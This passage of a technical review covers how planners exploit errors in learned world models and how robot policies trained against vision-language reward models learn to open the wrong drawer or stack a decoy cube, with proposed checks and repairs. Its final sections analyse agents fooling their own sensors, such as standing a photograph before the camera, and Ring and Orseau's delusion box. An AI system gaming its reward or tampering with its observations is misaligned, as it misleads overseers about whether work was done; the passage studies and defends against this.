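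On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The decline was much smaller on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

These averages understate the losses, because the problems a search newly solves offset those it loses. Among the problems solved at some iteration, the *adversarial rate* is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some iteration, and its final plans failed 64 of those, a rate of 52 per cent. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Its last column shows the success rate with the *round-trip check*, the remedy that Tian and colleagues propose.

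| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
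| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven combinations, which include both planners and all three world models, lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8 per cent. This rate counts a problem as solved if even one of the 30 plans reached the goal, so chance can also raise it. That may explain part of the 16 per cent on Cube, where overall success fell by only four points, but it cannot explain the steep overall decline on Wall.

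Two obvious defences helped little. Clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent, but left it at 16 per cent on Cube, where the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Novelty scores, which flag predictions unlike the training data, separated failing plans from successful ones little better than chance. The best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. CEM selected plans whose predicted endings resembled the goal image, so even the failing plans had realistic predicted endings.

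### A labelling error on Wall

The high rate for DINO-WM on Wall comes from a mismatch in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, though its validation loss looked normal. CEM exploited this error with adversarial plans whose actions were too large.

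When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent and its success rate rose to 0.82. The same fine-tuning with the original labels gave a success rate of only 0.42 on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training. The Wall results therefore show how much damage one systematic error can do, but they probably overstate the problem for a typical world model.

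The researchers also executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost. By iteration 20, it was only 44 per cent. This percentage corresponds to the fraction of a score that reflects true value in the selection formula for random errors. It may fall because CEM's candidates become more alike, so the real differences between them shrink, or because the search reaches actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

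### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A plan contains the actions that are supposed to cause its predicted states. The round-trip check tests whether the two fit together:

1. Before any planning, a small network $g$ trains on pairs of consecutive latent states from real recordings. It learns to recover the sum $s$ of the five actions between them.
2. During planning, the world model predicts the latent states for each candidate as usual.
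3. The network estimates the sum of the actions from each pair of consecutive predicted states.
4. The planner averages the squared differences between the estimated and planned sums, and adds this penalty to the predicted cost before ranking the candidates.

For a plan with $H$ blocks $a_t$, the penalty $r$ and the new cost are

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,\qquad c_{\text{new}}(a)=\hat c(a)+w\,r(a),\qquad w=\beta\,\frac{\sigma_{\hat c}}{\sigma_r}.$$

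The ratio of standard deviations σ, taken over the current candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the actions in a block on Wall add up to 4. The real agent would move 8 units, but the faulty model predicts that it will move only 4. In real images, the agent moves 4 units when its actions add up to 2. The network therefore estimates 2, and the block's squared difference is (4 − 2)² = 4.

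The network recovers only the sum of the actions because many action sequences lead from one state to the same next state. For example, five small steps can end in the same place as one large step followed by four pauses. Given the two states on TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.96 but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average would.

With the check, CEM's adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Its success rate rose to 0.76, compared with 0.56 for stopping the search at its best iteration and 0.61 for penalising disagreement among five dynamics models. The check added 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube, and training the network took 15 minutes or less.

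The check does not make unlimited search safe. When CEM ran for 60 iterations on Wall instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, perhaps because the longer search found plans with both a low predicted cost and a low penalty. The check may also miss some errors. If a model correctly predicts the arm's movement but wrongly predicts that the cube moves with it, the actions still match the arm's movement. Success was lower with the check on five of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, most of all for JEPA-WM on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, which takes about 50 problems.

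*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduced the idea of comparing planned actions with inferred ones, and tested it on four world models and six tasks. The method improved planning throughout and matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation. ACID infers each action instead of the sum of a block, but the two methods have the same target if the world model predicts one state per action.

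Tian and colleagues compared the two targets for blocks of five actions, using the same small network. The single-action version reached 0.64 on Wall and 0.71 on Cube, while the sum reached 0.76 and 0.79. They tuned the penalty weight for their own method but used ACID's published weights. The sum also did better on all three tasks when both used equal weights.

### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

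An earlier remedy keeps the search close to recorded behaviour. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, describe planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own dynamics model. They train a second network, $d$, to remove artificial noise from short windows $x_\tau$ of recorded observations and actions. The planner then maximises

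$$G_{\text{reg}} = G-\alpha\sum_{\tau}\lVert d(x_\tau)-x_\tau\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is the predicted return. The network changes a familiar window only slightly but pulls an unfamiliar one towards the recorded data, so unfamiliar plans get a larger penalty. Because the windows include actions as well as observations, the penalty can also detect an ordinary action paired with a result that never followed it in the data. A novelty score for the final predicted state cannot.

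The agents received measurements of the state and a known reward function, so only errors in the dynamics model could mislead them. On the Half-cheetah running task, planning with the gradient optimiser Adam failed completely without the penalty and earned an average return of 12,796 with it. CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967. This gain is much less certain than Adam's, because the spread around each average was about 3,000. On a simple cart-and-pole task, the same search showed no exploitation, and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

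A planner might exploit errors in the denoising network too. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because the network learns the direction in which trajectories become more familiar rather than a familiarity score. But in their experiments they use the squared size of the network's correction as a penalty, and the planner can lower that score like any other. The penalty worked on Half-cheetah, but those results don't show that it would still work if the planner searched for longer.

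### Retraining the model on worst-case inputs

The world model itself can also change. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, fine-tuned DINO-WM on inputs chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. They add small perturbations to a recorded latent state and action, but keep the recorded next state as the target:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\lVert f(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

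Strict limits keep the perturbations $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small, and a single gradient step finds an approximate maximum. Training on the perturbed inputs requires no new recordings and makes the predictions less sensitive to tiny changes in the plan, which smooths the cost surface that a gradient planner descends. Perturbing the latent state too much can make planning worse, because the target is then no longer a reasonable outcome.

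Agrawal and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the planner's mistakes, which involved executing the gradient planner's action sequences in the simulator and adding the real results to the training data. The table shows success rates in per cent over 50 problems per task, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
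|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial fine-tuning made the gradient planner perform as well as CEM or better, in about a tenth of the planning time. Training on the planner's own plans made no difference on two of the three tasks and did not shrink the gap between predicted and true cost. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the shape of the cost surface matters more than the coverage of the data. That conclusion may apply only to gradient search, because WoVR's policies benefited when its world model trained on new recordings of those policies.

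### Gradient search and sampling

A gradient planner can follow an error in the model directly, whereas CEM finds only errors that its samples happen to hit. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the gradient planner's predicted cost fell but its true cost did not, while CEM showed almost no gap between the two. But they measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of zero for CEM. CEM's rate of 52 per cent on Wall shows that sampling does not protect a planner in general.

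In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed a gradient planner step by step in a maze, using a world model that plans at three time scales. They executed its plans from 720 saved simulator states and measured the true error, which is the distance to the current subgoal. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 gradient steps but was 23.4 after 90 steps, although the predicted error fell throughout.

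They then tested whether the model could still rank finished plans. At 300 states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the predicted order with the real one.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | True error of the chosen plan | Average underestimate of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient search | −0.03 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
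| network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked the gradient planner's optimised plans no better than chance. Some of this would happen without exploitation, because eight optimised plans probably differ less in quality than eight recorded ones and so are harder to rank. The model's underestimates are clearer evidence of exploitation, because they were nine times as large for the optimised plans as for the recorded ones.

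The recorded actions were the easiest to rank but led to the worst choice, because the researchers had selected them for their starting state, not for the goal. The proposal network had learned from recordings which actions connect a given state to a given goal. Picking the best of 100 of its proposals, without any gradient steps, lowered the true error to 20.2, which was lower than the gradient planner reached at any tested number of steps.

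### Failures that more search would fix

A planner can fail because it exploited errors in its model or because its search never tried a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by computing the predicted cost of a known solution. If this is lower than the predicted cost of every plan that CEM tried, the planner would have chosen the solution had it sampled it. If one of those plans has a lower predicted cost than the solution, the model's errors led the planner to prefer a worse plan.

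On PushT, the known solution had the lowest cost in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it never did. The distance to the goal image separated Metaworld successes from failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 when computed on the frames that the simulator reached, but only 0.54, close to chance, when computed on predicted frames. The distance measure itself was therefore not the problem on Metaworld.

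*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) also finds that many failures come from the search. With the same models, cost functions and budgets, a CEM variant with better sampling avoided 74 of 135 failures reported for three families of world models.

On Wall, Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures as failures of search. This can be true despite the high adversarial rate there, because an adversarial plan can have a lower predicted cost than the rough but successful plan that CEM found earlier, and a higher one than an exact solution that CEM never sampled. In that case, better candidates would help, but running the same search for longer may not. Tripling the number of candidates raised DINO-WM's success on Wall only from 0.39 to 0.45, and doubling the iterations lowered it to 0.28.

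### Replanning

Most published success rates come from agents that replan, which gives them a chance to recover from an adversarial plan. Tian and colleagues measured a success rate on Wall of 0.88 for plain CEM with replanning, and 0.89 when the round-trip check was added. The standard procedure on Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Replanning helped less on Cube, where plain CEM reached 0.70 and the check raised this to 0.81. Plain CEM did better with replanning than without it on both tasks, so a planner can score well on a benchmark even if its individual searches often end in adversarial plans.

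Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that a planner that starts each search from its previous plan in effect optimises the same plan for many more iterations. Each new camera image corrects the starting state but not the model's errors.

### A planner trained inside the model

RP1, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, needs 9 predicted rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. At each of eight steps, a network receives the current plan, its predicted value and the gradient of that value, and computes a change to the plan. The network learns these changes by training through a frozen world model, so most of the optimisation happens before the robot faces a problem and isn't counted in the 9 rollouts.

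On Cube with the world model LeWM, RP1 succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time for nearby goals. Its failures included phantom grasps, in which the gripper missed the cube but the world model predicted that the cube had attached to the arm. The researchers let RP1 act in the simulator, fine-tuned the world model on the resulting episodes and retrained the planner. Success rose to 95.0 per cent with LeWM and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another world model, PLDM. Phantom grasps became much rarer with LeWM but did not disappear.

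RP1 also uses a trained score. Its critic estimates how many steps remain to the goal, and this estimate handles walls better than a feature distance does. Using this critic with LeWM raised CEM's success on TwoRoom with distant goals from 13.3 to 73.0 per cent. On Reacher, which requires moving a two-jointed arm to a target pose, the critic lowered CEM's success from 98.7 to 88.0 per cent. CEM may have exploited errors in the critic, or the critic may have ranked plans badly from the start. Distinguishing the two would require the true cost after each iteration.

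### Searching only among familiar actions

A planner can avoid many strange plans by limiting which action sequences it considers. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) trains a video world model and a behaviour model on about four hours of recordings of a person moving a robot arm without a fixed task. The behaviour model proposes short action sequences, and a Monte Carlo tree search adds only these to its tree. This should keep the search where the world model's predictions are accurate.

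Khorrambakht and colleagues tested the system on pushing a T-shaped block to the centre of a board. With a reward model trained on videos of the task, the tree search brought the block within 2.5 centimetres of the target in 69 per cent of 100 trials, compared with 49 per cent for the better of two imitation policies. However, they measured these rates inside the world model, where a false prediction of success counts as a success. The tree search had chosen its plans using that same model, so the comparison favours the tree search. They also ran plans on the real robot but report no success rate, and they did not test the search without the behaviour model.

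The restriction also leaves some room for exploitation. To score a new branch, the planner simulates several continuations and takes the highest total reward reached at any point in any of them. A single frame with an overestimated reward can therefore raise a branch's score, even if every action in the branch is familiar.

Other experiments give better evidence for restricting the search. The goal-directed proposals in CriticJEPA led to lower true errors than gradient search when both started from the same simulator states. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) has planners search over learned skills instead of raw actions. For goals 80 steps away, simply picking the best initial sample performed best or nearly best on three tasks, with success rates of 76 to 94 per cent.

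On Metaworld, where the model's predictions misled CEM, Jia and colleagues stopped using the model to choose actions. They retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the current problem and executed their average. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks. When the world model chose among retrieved sequences instead, the planner solved at most 87.

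## Training robot policies against a fixed visual reward

A conventional physics simulator has no learned dynamics model that could mispredict outcomes, so when a policy trains in one, any gap between the learned and the true reward comes from the reward model or from the limits of its camera view.

The agents in these experiments are trained policies, not decision-time planners. The same selection effect occurs because training reinforces the attempts with the highest learned scores, including those that the reward model overrates. But training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces at least occasionally.

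### Early results in video games

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* collects people's comparisons of clips throughout training, so the reward model keeps learning about the policy's latest behaviour. One variant collected all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and human error cannot explain this because the comparisons in this test came from the game's own score.

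*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested fixed reward models more directly. For each of nine games, the researchers froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued, the researchers saw only temporary drops in score, because new comparisons could correct the reward model once the exploit became common.

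In the three Atari games, anyone who plotted the true score would have noticed the reward hacking. It is harder to notice if the success rate rises at the same time.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An attempt was a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer ended less open than that and the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The researchers measured both outcomes from the simulator's state, while the reward model received only camera images and the instruction.

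The robot used a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates a short sequence of movements by refining random noise over several steps. It first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to adjust the 252 million parameters of its denoising network over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the main experiment, the reward was the success probability that Robometer, the vision-language reward model, predicted for the last of eight frames. In the control runs, the reward was based on how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as measured by the simulator, with full reward at 54 millimetres.

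The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
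| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the control runs. All these runs had the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, so the reward must have caused the difference. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, also rose more under Robometer (15.7 points) than under the simulator's measurement (5.0 points).

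Liang and colleagues had already seen RoboReward give the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, and they presented Robometer as a more reliable signal. In their tests on new scenes, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6 per cent of pairs showing different tasks. That test used Robometer's preference output, while Luo and colleagues trained on its success output. The drawer videos are probably also harder to tell apart, because they may differ only in which drawer moves.

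To test what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored finished attempts under different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero. But under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, but by a smaller margin. Both models evidently detected that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

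Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning has the same weakness. It penalizes each step and ends an episode when the predicted success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, this threshold accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures and only 73 per cent of the successes. It also stopped the wrong-object failures earlier, after 236 steps on average instead of 295, so opening the wrong drawer reduced the total step penalty.

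### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues ran some of the trained policies on a real robot arm without further training, in front of a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. The starting policy and the policies from each reward completed 120 trials each.

The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 10.0 per cent for policies trained on the simulator's measurement and 24.2 per cent for those trained on Robometer. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two trained groups is about 4 to 25 percentage points. The effect therefore carried over to real hardware, though its size is uncertain.

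The evidence that success also rose is weaker on the real robot. The success rate went from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent for policies trained with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent for those trained with the simulator's measurement. The interval for the Robometer policies' increase includes zero.

### Why the usual checks pass

Engineers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the policy's success rate rises during training. Lee's simulation results support the use of accuracy tests. Lee trained policies on three tasks with reward models taken from different stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the policy's final performance. Luo and colleagues' findings are consistent with this result, since Robometer did raise the success rate, but a correlation with success does not show which failures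 become more common.

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer separated successes from all failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, the area was only 0.539. The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer separated successes from those with an area of 0.914. The overall area is exactly the weighted average of the two:

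$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.850 .$$

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero, and the overall area would still be 0.76.

The success rate rose because training turned many unproductive attempts into successes. Luo and colleagues traced this in a second drawer study by comparing what the robot did from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 unproductive attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. An engineer who watched only the success rate would miss the 189 unproductive attempts that became wrong-object failures.

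The pattern was similar in this second study, although the comparison is less clean than the main one because the policy had already trained against both reward models. Training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on the simulator's measurement raised success by 13.3 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.6.

### Applying the reweighting rule

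The reweighting formula derived earlier explains why both outcomes grew. For weak optimisation, it predicts each outcome's change from its share of attempts and the difference between its mean score and the overall mean of 0.32. The last column shows the product of these two quantities, without the common factor 1/β, where β is the penalty strength.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Mean score | Share × (mean score − 0.32) |
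|---|---|---|---|
| success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.055 |
| wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.041 |
| other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.096 |

Wrong-object failures scored well above the average attempt because most attempts were failures with low scores. Ranking successes above wrong-object failures more accurately would not have been enough to stop these failures from becoming more common.

The rule predicts the direction of change better than its size. To estimate the size, Luo and colleagues chose β so that the reweighted attempts matched the measured gain in learned reward. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual rises over eight runs, including three from a repetition of the experiment, were 10.0 and 10.2. For a success classifier trained on simulator labels, the method predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the actual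 gain. Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training a large network also produces new ones.

Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. In another experiment, the researchers froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A second run with the same algorithm gave nearly the same result. The highest-scoring noise sequences tended to open the wrong drawer, so as the selector concentrated on them, successes became less common along with unproductive attempts. This is overoptimisation in the usual sense, and it can be detected from the success rate.

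### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

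This used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and for a real robot, a person can assign them by watching the videos.

The fourth step requires knowing which attempts could become wrong-object failures. On the drawer task, any attempt could. The answer was different on a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Half of the policy's demonstrations had stacked the decoy, and the policy chose a cube mainly by its position. More wrong stacks therefore meant fewer correct ones, so the researchers compared wrong stacks with correct stacks instead of with all attempts.

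Robometer's scores also depended on which position the cube came from. With a decoy of almost the same red, stacking the correct cube scored an average of 0.73 from the second position and 0.55 from the first. Stacking the decoy averaged 0.67 and 0.52, so the decoy from the second position scored higher on average than the correct cube from the first.

When the decoy was in the second position, the check predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. After the researchers swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success above 80 per cent. Robometer had the same bias towards the second position in both cases, but after the swap the correct cube was in that position.

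In a third arrangement, the target lay in the first position and the policy trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube low scores. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, it learned from these low scores to take the cube from the first position, and it stopped stacking the near-red decoy too.

The table lists all nine studies. The comparison score is the mean over all attempts for the drawer task, but only over correct stacks for the stacking task. The last column shows how many more points wrong-object failures rose by with the learned reward than with the simulator's true reward.

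| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Excess over true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | rise | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | rise | 14% → 26% | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | rise | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | rise | 17% → 20% | 5.3 |
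| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy second, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | rise | 20% → 69% | 68.8 |
| Stacking, decoy first, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colours, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy second, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

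All nine predictions agreed with the results. Luo and colleagues made them before training, except in the two drawer studies that used unrepaired Robometer as the final reward. The results are not fully independent, because four of the drawer studies share one starting policy.

The choice of comparison also mattered. In all three stacking arrangements with unrepaired Robometer, wrong stacks scored above the average of all attempts. Comparing them with that average, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted a rise in two of the three. The researchers chose the right comparison in advance, but only because they had studied how the policy picked its cubes. An engineer with an unfamiliar policy would have to study it the same way first.

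### Putting the other objects back

In a wrong-object failure, the robot gets its score by moving something the instruction does not mention. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, they reset the simulator to each of the eight frames, return every unnamed object to its starting position, leave the robot and the named object where they were, and render the image again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new video shows its arm moving while that drawer stays still.

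On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the stacking task with the decoy in the second position, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and no wrong stacks remained. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the original reward, but opened the wrong drawer less than half as often, in 10.8 per cent of trials.

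In a control run, the researchers rendered the images again without resetting the objects. Wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 72 to 133 out of 512, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. The same control on the stacking task reduced successes from 24 to 1 out of 128 in two of three runs. On the stacking task, a falling success rate would have exposed the problem, because each wrong stack replaced a possible correct one.

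Simpler repairs did not work. One rule gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far, and training under the rule cut successes to 25. Another repair scored each attempt under both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" and subtracted the second score from the first. On finished attempts, this difference mostly ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer could not match the instruction to the right drawer. Stopping training earlier would have reduced wrong-object failures but not prevented them, because they increased as the policy moved further from its starting point.

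When training began from the second starting policy, a success classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier needs labels and applies to only one task, whereas the re-rendered reward needs no labels but requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. Luo and colleagues trained every policy in simulation and used the real robot only for testing. A robot learning in a real kitchen would need some way to edit its recorded video to put the upper drawer back.

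The repaired reward also doesn't penalise side effects, so a robot that opens both drawers scores about the same as one that opens only the middle drawer. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 percentage points under this reward, close to the 5.0-point rise under the simulator's measurement, which also ignores the other drawers.

The experiments cover two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and a kind of failure that the researchers had defined beforehand. The check groups any failure nobody anticipated with the other failures, where a low average can hide a few high-scoring attempts. It also cannot score a trick that the starting policy never tries. Re-rendering does not help when the robot itself makes the image misleading. For example, an arm that blocks the camera's view of the middle drawer still blocks it after the simulator has put the other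 drawers back.

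## Changing what the camera sees instead of the world

When the robot's arm hides the middle drawer, no reward model can detect from the image whether the drawer is open. If an agent can produce the same image in two ways, it will choose the easier one, even when the reward model scores every image as well as possible and the dynamics model predicts every image correctly.

### Two states, one image

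Let $O(s)$ be the camera's image of state $s$. A reward model whose only input is this image gives two states the same score whenever $O(s_1)=O(s_2)$, however much their true rewards differ.

Suppose someone has left a photograph of the cabinet, with its middle drawer open, on the kitchen counter. The robot can pull the handle, which takes 15 steps and works four times out of five. Or it can stand the photograph in front of the lens, which takes 5 steps and always works. Both plans then lead to the same image $o^*$. If every other image scores 0 and γ is 0.99, a decision-time planner computes

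$$V(\text{pull}) = 0.8 \times 0.99^{15}\,\hat r(o^*) = 0.69\,\hat r(o^*), \qquad V(\text{photograph}) = 0.99^{5}\,\hat r(o^*) = 0.95\,\hat r(o^*).$$

The true values are 0.69 and 0, but the planner puts up the photograph for every positive $\hat r(o^*)$, because this score multiplies both of the planner's estimates and so cannot change their order.

Retraining the reward model on the robot's own attempts doesn't help either. If a share $q$ of the training examples of $o^*$ come from the photograph, the most accurate score for $o^*$ is $1-q$. As the planner adds more photograph examples to the data, the values of opening the drawer and of using the photograph shrink by the same factor, until the robot has no reason to do either. A better dynamics model can make things worse, since the planner finds the photograph plan only if its model predicts how the photograph will change the image.

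### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau analysed the general case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations. Each action consists of a command to the world and a program $d$ for the box. The world returns an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. The photograph is a delusion box with a single program, which replaces every image with the same picture.

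Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The first receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

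$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 0.67 with an average reward of 0.5, and 0.91 with an average reward of 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it needs to be more certain. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become certain enough.

The second agent's goal is a pattern of observations, much like the goal image a robot plans towards. It uses the box if that produces the pattern sooner. An agent that maximises correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

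Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not give full proofs. The results also concern agents that find the best available plan. A planner that samples a few hundred action sequences may never try one that puts up a photograph.

### Utility on the modelled state

A possible answer is to define the goal over the world that the agent infers, not over what it observes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent that first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of observations and actions. It then averages a utility over the hidden histories $z$ that the model considers possible:

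$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The history includes the agent's actions. The two drawer plans end with the same image, but only one history contains the command that put up the photograph. If the model attributes the final image to the photograph, it infers that the drawer is still closed, and the plan gets no reward.

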